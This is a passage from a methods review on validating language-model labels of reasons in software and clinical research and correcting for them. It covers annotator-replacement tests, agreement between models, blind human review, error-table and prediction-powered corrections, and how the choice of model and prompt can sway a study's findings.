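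The choice of margin matters at least as much as the number of commits. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin (epsilon) of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled non-experts such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that expert labels are the most expensive and the hardest to match. With an epsilon of 0.2, the 100 commits in the example give a t of about −2.5, and the model passes even after the correction. When the researchers varied the margin in their own data, nearly every model passed above 0.3 and failed below 0.05. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the labels can therefore largely determine whether the model passes.

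A model can also pass without being as good as the person. With an epsilon of 0.2 and enough commits, a model would pass even if it did worse than Ana on 30% of the commits and better on 15%.

When six models from 2024 were tested on ten collections of human labels, at least one model passed on nine of the collections with some prompt, but results differed between questions about the same items. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour and struggled with questions about shape. A codebook with several labels therefore needs a separate test for each one, since a model might be fit to label the goal of a code change but not the need for it.

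When most labels are the same, a poor model can pass the test. In one collection, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral, a small model, gave similarly skewed scores. It did at least as well as the left-out person 87% of the time and passed, although its scores across the whole collection hardly correlated with people's (0.12). The other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and did much worse. The same could happen with the reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests, about three quarters of which are "unclear". Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

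Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, and the calculation does not prevent a researcher from recruiting them on purpose. As a safeguard, the test's developers ask users to publish the agreement between the human annotators and, when that agreement is low, to use more items and a margin of 0.1 or less.

### Replacing one label in a panel

The t-test needs at least 30 labels from each annotator, and the researcher has to know who gave each label. Large projects often have many people label a few items each. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for these projects that does not use the annotators' identities.

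The researcher draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. In a copy of this set of labels, the researcher replaces one of each item's three labels, chosen at random, with the model's label. The researcher then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both sets, records the difference, and repeats the process several hundred times with new samples.

The margin depends on how much people disagree. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth when the model replaces one human label in three. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04. If alpha is 0.90, it may fall by at most 0.01. The model passes if the drop in alpha stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

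Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels, where they knew the right answers. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models.

The researchers then ran the test with 18 models on 20 real collections of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-collection pairings (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each model used its best of up to five prompts. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because they picked the best prompt on the same items they used for the test.

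Whether a model could stand in for a human annotator depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed the test on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed it on a dataset about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, people agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of their labels with a model's lowered alpha to 0.61 at best.

One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has independent correct answers, so it can be used to check the test itself. It contains small photographs that people sorted by what they show. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

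Passing the test means little when human annotators barely agree. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is under 0.2. That threshold is far lower than 0.667, the level below which Krippendorff would discard the data. A model that passes when alpha is 0.25 can replace an annotator on a task that people can't do consistently, so a researcher who wants reliable reasons should rewrite the codebook first.

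A model can also pass the test overall but fail it for some groups of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers drew the panels from all annotators. When the researchers ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

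### Errors that the model shares with people

Omar and colleagues state that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators. The alternative annotator test has the same limitation, since both tests use only other people's labels as the reference.

Agreement with human annotators can be a misleading test when the labels are reasons and the model has more information than the annotators do. Suppose three people and a model see only the commit message "Dropping ALPN support" and all label the commit as clean-up. Their agreement counts in the model's favour. If a second model also receives the linked discussion threads and correctly labels the commit as a bug fix, it lowers the panel's agreement and is less likely to pass. Researchers can avoid penalising the better reading by giving the human annotators everything the model receives, though this slows their work.

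A variation of the alternative annotator test offers a more direct remedy. Calderon and colleagues designed it for projects that can afford only one expert. The researcher recruits some people with less expertise and tests whether they or the model match the expert better. In rationale studies, the people who made the decisions could take the expert's place. A researcher could ask developers why they made 100 of their own commits, then test whether the model or outside readers come closer to their answers. The developers may tidy up their answers in hindsight, but the test would at least measure what researchers in most of these studies want to know, which a panel of outsiders, with or without a model, cannot show.

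### Agreement between models

Running three models on the same items is inexpensive, and agreement between them could show where people can trust their labels. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, using ten labelling tasks from earlier studies. The table gives the average alpha between pairs of annotators for six of the tasks, with the three strongest models of the time.

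| Task | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Does a variable's name suit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Are two summaries of a function similar? | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Is a summary of a function concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Does a requirement state a cause and its effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
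| Did a code change resolve an automatic warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Across all ten tasks, the models agreed more with people on the tasks where they agreed more with each other. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.65. Much of that comes from the last two rows, as the published averages for the other eight tasks give a correlation of only about 0.4. Low agreement between models is therefore a good warning that they may not match human judgement, but high agreement is weaker evidence that they do. For example, models agreed closely on whether a summary was concise, but people agreed neither with the models nor with each other.

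Ahmed and colleagues propose that a model can safely replace one human rating on every item if agreement among the models is above 0.5. In their own results on the similarity of summaries, however, a model could replace a rating on only half of the items before the panel's agreement dropped noticeably, though the models agreed at 0.68.

They also warn against replacing more than one human annotator with a model. On most of these tasks, models agree with each other more than people do, so a panel with two models will look more reliable even if its labels are no better.

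Agreement between models can also help to identify individual items that a model can label in place of a human. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tested this on 618 commits that a person had sorted by purpose into four categories. All three models gave the same label to 521 commits, and that label matched the human one in 86.0% of them. On 94 commits, two models agreed and the third did not; the majority label matched the human one in 54.3% of these, and the third model's label in 36.2%. All three models differed on the remaining three commits.

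A researcher who reviewed only the 97 disputed commits would correct about 43 wrong majority labels and settle the three undecided ones. Checking 97 commits at random would turn up only about 19 such cases, so disagreement is a useful guide. But this review would miss about 73 commits on which all three models agreed on a label that differed from the human one, and these make up more than 60% of the majority vote's errors.

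Each model matched the human label on about 80% of the commits. If three annotators of that accuracy made their mistakes independently and chose evenly among the wrong labels, they would all pick the same wrong label on fewer than one commit in 618. The models also agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84) much more than each agreed with the human labels (kappa of about 0.7), which points to shared errors.

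Some of the 73 may be the human labeller's mistakes, since a second person agreed with the labeller on only 76 of 100 commits. To find out, someone who doesn't know either answer would have to label the 73 again.

### Confidence and the wording of explanations

A single model's confidence can also help identify which of its labels are doubtful. Ahmed and colleagues replaced one human rating with GPT-4's on the items where GPT-4 assigned the highest probability to its own answer. On the two tasks where models agreed least with each other, GPT-4 could supply that rating for 50% to 60% of the items before agreement fell noticeably below the human level. Choosing items at random generally worked less well. But on most tasks, even among the tenth of items on which GPT-4 was most confident, some of its answers contradicted the majority of the annotators.

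In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a model's explanation indicates whether its label is correct. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled what teachers were doing when they spoke in mathematics lessons, such as repeating a pupil's words or asking for reasons, and wrote a short explanation for each label. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict, from the words of these explanations alone, whether each label matched the experts'.

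The best classifier was right about 81% of the 6,110 test labels, with an F1 of 0.83. Its published scores imply that only about 54% of the models' labels were correct, and that the classifier flagged about three quarters of the wrong labels and 15% of the right ones. That would make it a useful filter, but the researchers split the labels at random, so different models' explanations of the same remark could appear in both training and testing, which may have raised the score.

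Explanations of wrong labels were usually longer than explanations of correct ones, with more hedges, such as "might" and "could", and slightly fewer words like "because". The researchers interpret the hedges as signs of the model's uncertainty, but one of their examples doesn't fit. In it, a model explains that a teacher was clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. The label was wrong, but the "might" is part of the idea being discussed in the lesson and doesn't express doubt about the label.

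The method worked best for labels that depend on visible features, with an F1 of 0.86 for asking pupils to be accurate and 0.78 for restating their words. F1 fell to 0.48 for asking pupils for their reasoning and 0.46 for getting them to respond to each other's ideas, even with a separate classifier for each label. Unstated reasons for decisions resemble the labels on which the method did badly. The classifiers learned from more than 24,000 labels whose correctness the researchers already knew, which few studies of reasons could supply.

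### A second pass by a model

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had a model check labels that it had already assigned. The texts were emails in which senior members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, debated whether a project on probation had succeeded. The labels recorded which of six reasons the writers relied on, such as the health of the project's community or the involvement of its mentors.

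GPT-4o labelled 3,149 emails for each consideration and briefly justified each label. Its F1 was between 0.74 and 1.00 on a test set that the researchers had enriched with positive examples. One researcher then checked 60 of its positive labels for each consideration, drawn from the whole collection. Between 8% and 53% of these were wrong, depending on the consideration, and the error rate was highest for mentor involvement.

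A model can score well on a test set and then fail on a collection where the label is rare. Suppose a model finds 90% of the emails that mention a consideration and wrongly marks 5% of the others. In a test set where half of the emails mention it, about 95% of the model's positive labels are right. In a collection where only 4% mention it, about 43% are right. A researcher who tests a model on a balanced sample therefore has to check its positive labels again in the real collection.

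The model made two kinds of error. Sometimes it broke the definition, for example by marking an email for mentor involvement because the writer mentioned being a mentor. At other times it marked emails in which the writer discussed whether a criterion should count but didn't use it to judge the project. Argus made a similar mistake when it labelled real problems as the need for changes that didn't address them. Both tools found text that was on the right subject but played no part in the decision.

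The researchers described these two errors in a new prompt. The same model then used the prompt to reread each email it had marked for the four considerations on which it had performed worst, and confirmed or withdrew the label. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor involvement and from 0.52 to 0.69 for a project's technical and market appeal. For the other two it rose by 0.04 and 0.05.

The improvement is plausible but uncertain. The researchers wrote the prompt after studying the errors in the checked labels, then used those same labels to help estimate the gain. The random sample of 150 emails behind the final estimates contained only about six that truly concerned mentor involvement. Rereading only the positive labels also can't recover reasons the model missed. The pass succeeded because people had read hundreds of labels to find out what the model should look for, and a model told only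 to check its own work would not have had that guidance.

### Discussion between models

Human annotators resolve differences by talking, and some researchers have models do the same. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), two copies of GPT-4o mini labelled school dialogues, human rights cases, interview answers and medical abstracts, marking each label as present, absent or undecidable. When they disagreed, they debated for up to three rounds and wrote a new rule if they reached agreement. Both then labelled everything again with the discussions and new rules in the prompt.

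Kappa between the two copies of the model was above 0.85 on every label, but their F1 against the human labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 and averaged 0.68. The copies share nearly all of their tendencies, so their agreement is poor evidence that their labels are correct. Accuracy averaged 0.60 on the cases where they disagreed or one of them answered "undecidable".

Labels that provoked longer debates, with fewer resolved conflicts, had higher accuracy in the second round of labelling. Kim and Mitchell suggest that hard cases bring out details that clarify when a label applies. This is a correlation across only 20 labels, and it doesn't show that prolonging a debate would help. It is still a reason not to push models towards consensus. When two models can't settle a case, a researcher knows to look at it more closely, and forcing them to agree would remove that information.

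### Why people should label blind

All of these methods end with a person checking some labels, and the check is less useful if that person has already seen the model's answer. Dunivin and colleagues cite an experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara in which people tended to adopt the labels a model suggested. This changed the overall mix of labels and raised the measured performance of models when the researchers used those labels as the reference.

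The effect can be large even if reviewers are fairly careful. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 items, and a reviewer who sees its answers accepts half of its mistakes because they sound reasonable. The reviewer will then report an accuracy of 85%. The same bias would distort both replacement tests. If the human annotators all saw the model's labels, their own labels would shift towards the model's, and the model would then match the group better than any of them did.

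This problem is especially likely with reasons because a plausible reason is easy to accept. A reader who has just seen "the developer wanted to simplify the code" will find support for it in almost any refactoring. The clinical reviewer who checked GPT-4's reasons for changing contraceptives ran the same risk.

Dunivin and colleagues let the person checking the Apache labels read the model's justification, but only to find the relevant passage and classify the error. The reviewer had to judge each label from the email and the definition alone. The researchers admit that this left some risk of anchoring, in which seeing an answer pulls a person's judgement towards it. If the justifications did sway the reviewer, the true error rates were probably higher than the reported 8% to 53%.

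People who label blind miss things. Dunivin and colleagues note that human coders tire and skip passages in long texts, and that some disagreements turn out to be the person's oversight. A researcher can allow for this by having the person label the item blind, then showing them the model's answer and the sentence it is based on. If the person changes their mind, the researcher keeps both labels and uses the blind one to evaluate the model. The revised label is probably the better one to analyse.

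The choice of items to label blind also matters. The audit of infrastructure pull requests included cases on which the two models agreed, and the rejections that both had missed could be found only among those cases.

### A procedure

Published guidance on these methods can be combined into a short procedure:

1. Have at least three people label the same random sample separately and blind, using the same material that the model will receive. Calderon and colleagues find 50 to 100 items enough in most cases, but the worked example needed several hundred because the model was slightly worse than Ana. Describe who the annotators are and how they trained.
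2. Report their agreement for each label. If it is below 0.2, rewrite the codebook before testing any model.
3. Choose the model and the prompt on different items from those used for the test.
4. Fix the margin before looking at the results, and justify it.
5. Test each label separately, and each project or hospital too if the conclusions will compare them. Correct for the total number of tests. Report the share of annotators that the model beat, and how often it did at least as well as the left-out person.
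6. Report a second measure such as accuracy or F1 for each label, since a model can pass on lopsided labels by repeating the common one.
7. Once the model has labelled everything, have people check three sets of items blind: those on which several models disagree, a random sample of those on which they agree, and a sample of the positive labels for each rare reason.
8. Publish the individual human labels, the prompts and the exact version of the model, and repeat the test after any change of model.

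The random sample in step 7 is the only part of the procedure that can reveal errors on which all the models agree, and researchers need its results to correct their totals. It is also the most tempting part to skip, because it mostly confirms labels that were already right.

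## Drawing sound conclusions from imperfect labels

Researchers usually label reasons to compare groups, such as whether developers fix agents' code more often than people's, or whether side effects drive patients off one drug more often than another. Wrong labels can create such a difference or hide one, a problem that predates language models. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites a well-known study that linked 11 programming languages to bugs. That study identified bug fixes by keyword, and when Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, they found that 36% of the supposed fixes were not bug fixes. After they allowed for these errors and for differences between projects, only four languages still showed a link.

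### How errors create or hide a difference

Suppose a researcher has two sets of commits, one changing code written by people and one changing code written by agents, and 30% of each set are bug fixes. A model wrongly marks 10% of the other commits in each set as fixes. It recognises 80% of the real fixes to people's code but only 60% of those to agents' code, perhaps because developers describe the two kinds of fix differently.

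| Per 100 commits | People's code | Agents' code |
|---|---|---|
| Real fixes | 30 | 30 |
| Real fixes the model finds | 24 | 18 |
| Other commits it marks as fixes | 7 | 7 |
| Fixes it reports | 31 | 25 |

The researcher would wrongly conclude that developers fix agents' code less often. The model's accuracy looks respectable, at 87% on one set and 81% on the other. Labelling more commits makes the false difference look more convincing. With 1,000 commits in each set, its p-value is about 0.003, and it keeps falling as the sets grow because more data reduces random variation but doesn't change the model's error rates.

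The same errors can hide a real difference. If 42% of the commits to agents' code were fixes, the model would label 31% of the commits in each set as fixes. Equal error rates in the two sets do less harm, but they still shrink differences. A model that found 70% of the real fixes in each set would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 6.

### Correcting shares with an error table

Someone who knows the model's error rates can work backwards from the reported share to the true one. Let $p$ be the true share of fixes, $s$ the fraction of real fixes that the model finds, and $f$ the fraction of other commits that it wrongly marks. The model reports a share of $q = sp + f(1-p)$, so

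$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

This gives (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30 for people's code and (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.30 for agents' code, which removes the false difference.

To estimate $s$ and $f$, the researcher has a person label a sample of commits by hand, then tabulates how often the model gives each label to the commits in each human category. With more than two categories, the table becomes a matrix $C$, where $C_{ij}$ is the fraction of commits truly in category $j$ that the model labels $i$. The reported shares are then $q = Cp$, and the researcher recovers the true shares with $p = C^{-1}q$.

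The method fails if the researcher uses one table for groups in which the model errs differently. Pooling the two sets gives $s = 0.70$ and corrected shares of 35% for people's code and 25% for agents' code, which widens a false gap from 6 points to 10.

Separate tables solve this but need many labels. In a hand-labelled sample of 100 commits to agents' code, only about 30 would be real fixes, so the estimate of $s$ would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Researchers sometimes test whether the model's accuracy differs between groups and use a single table if the test finds no difference, but the test can easily miss a real difference when the sample is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 87% and 81%, they would need to label nearly 600 commits in each group.

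### Adding the average difference between human and model

Another correction doesn't require a model of the errors. The researcher takes the model's share for the whole collection, then draws a random sample, labels it by hand, and adds the average difference between the human labels and the model's:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - m_j)$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the model labels a commit a fix and 0 otherwise, $h$ is the same for the human label, $N$ is the size of the collection and $n$ is the size of the sample. Suppose the model labels 30% of the whole collection as fixes. In the sample, it labels 32% as fixes and the person labels 26%. The model's share is 6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected share for the collection is 30 + (26 − 32) = 24%.

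The sample happens to contain more apparent fixes than the collection does (32% against 30%), so the method subtracts those two points from the person's 26%, giving an estimate of 24%.

To compare groups, the researcher applies the correction to each group separately. In the earlier example, the average difference would be about −1 point for people's code and +5 points for agents' code, which brings both estimates back to 30%.

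Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general framework that also covers medians and regression coefficients. They note that survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. Its 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{m-h}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{m-h}$ is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the human one, and $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance of the model's labels. The second term is small when the collection is large, so the width depends mostly on how often the model and the person disagree.

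Suppose the researcher labelled 400 of 10,000 commits by hand and disagreed with the model on 10% of those 400. The corrected estimate would be 24%, give or take 3.2 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 26%, give or take 4.3 points, and the researcher would need about 735 human labels to match the narrower interval. If the disagreement were 20%, the model's labels would not help, because the corrected interval would be slightly wider than the one from the human labels alone.

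### Known chances of selection

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related method, design-based supervised learning, for regressions on labelled documents. They show why it is needed with a simulation in which the labels are 90% accurate. A 95% confidence interval calculated directly from those labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

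Their method replaces each document's label with a number built from three ingredients:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

$\hat{g}_i$ is a prediction of the human label from the language model's label, made by a statistical model trained on the hand-labelled documents. $Y_i$ is the human label, $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the document and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the document is sampled for hand-labelling.

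For most commits, $\tilde{Y}_i$ is the prediction, say 0.7. If 4% of commits enter the sample and a person calls one of them a fix, its value becomes 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.04 = 8.2. If the person says it isn't a fix, the value is 0.7 − 0.7 / 0.04 = −16.8. These numbers are meaningless for a single commit, but each sampled commit represents 25, and on average the errors cancel. The researcher can then run an ordinary regression on the values, for example to test whether developers fix agents' code more often after controlling for project and size.

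Neither method needs the model to be accurate. Both have other requirements, which are easy to break in a study of reasons:

- Every item must have a known chance, greater than zero, of being labelled by hand. A researcher may sample disputed commits more heavily and divide by their higher probability. One who reviews only the commits on which models disagree gives all the others a chance of zero, so errors that the models share never enter the correction.
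- The sample must not be the one used to choose the prompt, or the average difference will look too small.
- The human labels must be right. If the person read only commit messages, the corrected share estimates what that person would have found by reading every message.

The formulas above also assume that the sampled items are independent. Commits from one project share authors and writing habits, so a model tends to repeat its mistakes within a project. Ignoring this dependence can make intervals far too narrow. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* compared how soon developers changed lines written by Devin and lines written by people. Intervals that treated each line as independent were about 50 times narrower than those that accounted for lines sharing a project.

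### Conflicting conclusions about agents' code

The same study shows how much a conclusion can depend on who or what did the labelling. The table groups developers' code changes by the author of the original code and gives the share of each group that were bug fixes. Supervised agents are agents that a developer directs, such as GitHub Copilot.

| Labels | People's code | Supervised agents' code | Devin's code |
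|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 34.2% | 36.2% | 30.6% |
| Majority vote of three models | 22.5% | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Majority vote, corrected with an error table | 23.6% | 24.0% | 24.4% |
| Human labels on 618 commits, weighted | 21.1% | 28.1% | 19.3% |

When the keyword rules labeled the reasons for code changes, developers appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than code written by people (p < 0.001), with fewer fixes and more adaptive and preventive changes. The difference was small, and it was not significant in the labels from any of the three models or the three ways of combining them (p ≥ 0.37). The rules agreed with human labels much less than the models did, so the difference probably came from errors in the rules' labels.

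In the hand-labelled sample, however, developers fixed code from supervised agents more often than code from people, and improved it less often (p = 0.038). This result would not remain significant after adjusting for the two comparisons. But a researcher with only those 618 commits might well have published it, despite having better labels than any model could supply.

The models' labels help to check this finding because they cover every commit. On the hand-labelled commits, the majority vote also shows more fixes to supervised agents' code, by 6.6 points compared with 8.1 in the human labels. On the 4,155 commits from these two groups that nobody had labelled by hand, the vote shows a gap of −0.3 points. The researchers conclude that the difference is specific to the hand-labelled sample and does not hold across the whole collection. The difference method supports this conclusion. It adds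 the vote's gap over all commits, 0.6 points, to the 1.5 points by which the human gap exceeds the vote's on the hand-labelled commits, which gives about 2 points, well within the margin of error.

The researchers made their own correction with an error table built from the 618 commits. When they used one table for all three groups, the corrected shares were within a percentage point of each other. They also tested whether the majority vote's accuracy depended on who wrote the code. It was 83.0% for supervised agents, 80.2% for people and 77.7% for Devin, and the test found no difference. But fewer than 100 of the labelled commits had changed Devin's code, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference. With a separate table for each group, Devin's corrected share was 26.1%, with an interval from 16.5% to 38.3%. The data therefore don't show that developers fix Devin's code more often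 than people's, but they don't rule out a large difference in either direction.

Label choice also mattered when the researchers applied a design similar to Xia and Miller's to their own data. Xia and Miller had found that agents' code receives more fixes than people's, with a hazard ratio of 1.49. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which something happens in two groups over time, and 1 means no difference. On the researchers' data, keyword labels gave a ratio of 0.68 and model labels gave 1.37. Neither is reliably different from 1, but a reader would take the first as a sign that agents' code needs less fixing and the second as a sign that it needs more.

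### Correcting the reasons for rejection

In Barrak and colleagues' study of infrastructure code, the model's errors differed between groups. Correcting the labels raised the share of refused pull requests that nobody intended to merge from 5.3% to 28.7% for those written by people, but only from 2.4% to 3.4% for those written by agents and submitted under developers' own names. The correction widened the gap between the two groups from about 3 points to about 25.

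The researchers applied the difference method to their audit. For each group of authors, the audit included 30 refused pull requests on which the two models agreed and 30 on which they disagreed. The researchers averaged the human-minus-model differences in each batch and weighted each average by the share of pull requests the batch represented.

Little evidence supports each corrected figure. If the models' overall agreement of 93% also held for people's pull requests, each error among the 30 cases where the models agreed would move the corrected share by 0.93 / 30, or about 3 points, while an error among the cases where they disagreed would move it by about 0.2 points. The rise from 5.3% to 28.7% would then depend on only seven or eight pull requests, which explains why the interval for the corrected share is 28 points wide.

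Rare reasons cause a further problem. Suppose the model has missed a reason that applies to 3% of the agreeing cases. A sample of 30 will contain none of them about 40% of the time. The correction and its estimated uncertainty are then both zero, which produces a narrow interval around a wrong number. In simulations by Barrak and colleagues, their 95% intervals contained the true value in 90% of samples for rejection reasons and 81% for types of change. The shortfall was mainly due to rare categories.

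They responded by also calculating more cautious intervals with the Agresti-Min adjustment, which adds a small artificial count to each outcome so that one absent from the sample isn't treated as impossible. They accept a difference between groups only if both the original and adjusted intervals exclude zero. Bug fixes appear to make up 15% to 16% of agents' pull requests and 8.6% of people's, but the researchers don't regard the difference as established under this rule. They do accept that agents that openly submit their own pull requests create new infrastructure more often than people do (34.0% against 21.4%).

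### How much the choice of model and prompt matters

A researcher who skips these corrections relies on whichever model and prompt produced the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often that choice changes a finding. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 published social science datasets, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

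They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that the British Conservative party's manifestos contain more economically right-wing sentences than Labour's. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with the human labels. The table shows the results for three of the models and for labels assigned at random.

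| Labels | Found a difference where there was none | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. The larger models missed far fewer real differences than the smallest one, but they found false differences just as often. Random labels rarely produce false differences because their errors are unrelated to the groups, whereas a model's errors are often related to them, as in the example where it recognised fixes to agents' code less often.

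A researcher who wanted a particular conclusion could usually reach it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models, a researcher could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

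These rates probably overstate the risk to a careful study of reasons. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones label better. About half of the comparisons split texts by whether they contain a keyword, so a model's errors are likely to differ between the groups. The result from human labels is classed as significant or not at a p-value of 0.05, so a few changed labels can flip a borderline case, and a second team of people would flip some too. Conclusions were least reliable near that threshold, where error rates approached 70%, but errors remained common well away from it.

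Good labelling scores gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 93% led to the wrong conclusion half of the time. Agreement between human annotators was not reliably related to this risk. A model that passed the alternative annotator test could still produce wrong conclusions, because a comparison between two groups depends on whether the model's errors fall evenly on both.

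The researchers also tried 21 ways of using a small number of human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without correction, left the rate of false differences at 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning reduced it considerably. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that asks people to label the items the model probably got wrong, reduced it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But both methods missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, up to 60 percentage points more.

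With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. A model's labels narrow the interval only if the model is accurate enough, and on many of these tasks it wasn't. With very few human labels, though, adding a strong model's labels reduced the risk.

Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to fix the model, the prompt and the statistical test before seeing any results, and to report the conclusion that each combination they tried would have led to. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* follows the second recommendation by reporting results for all seven of its classifiers. Researchers should also report the corrected estimate alongside the estimate from the random hand-labelled sample alone. If the two differ by more than their margins of error allow, the sampling or the correction has probably gone wrong.
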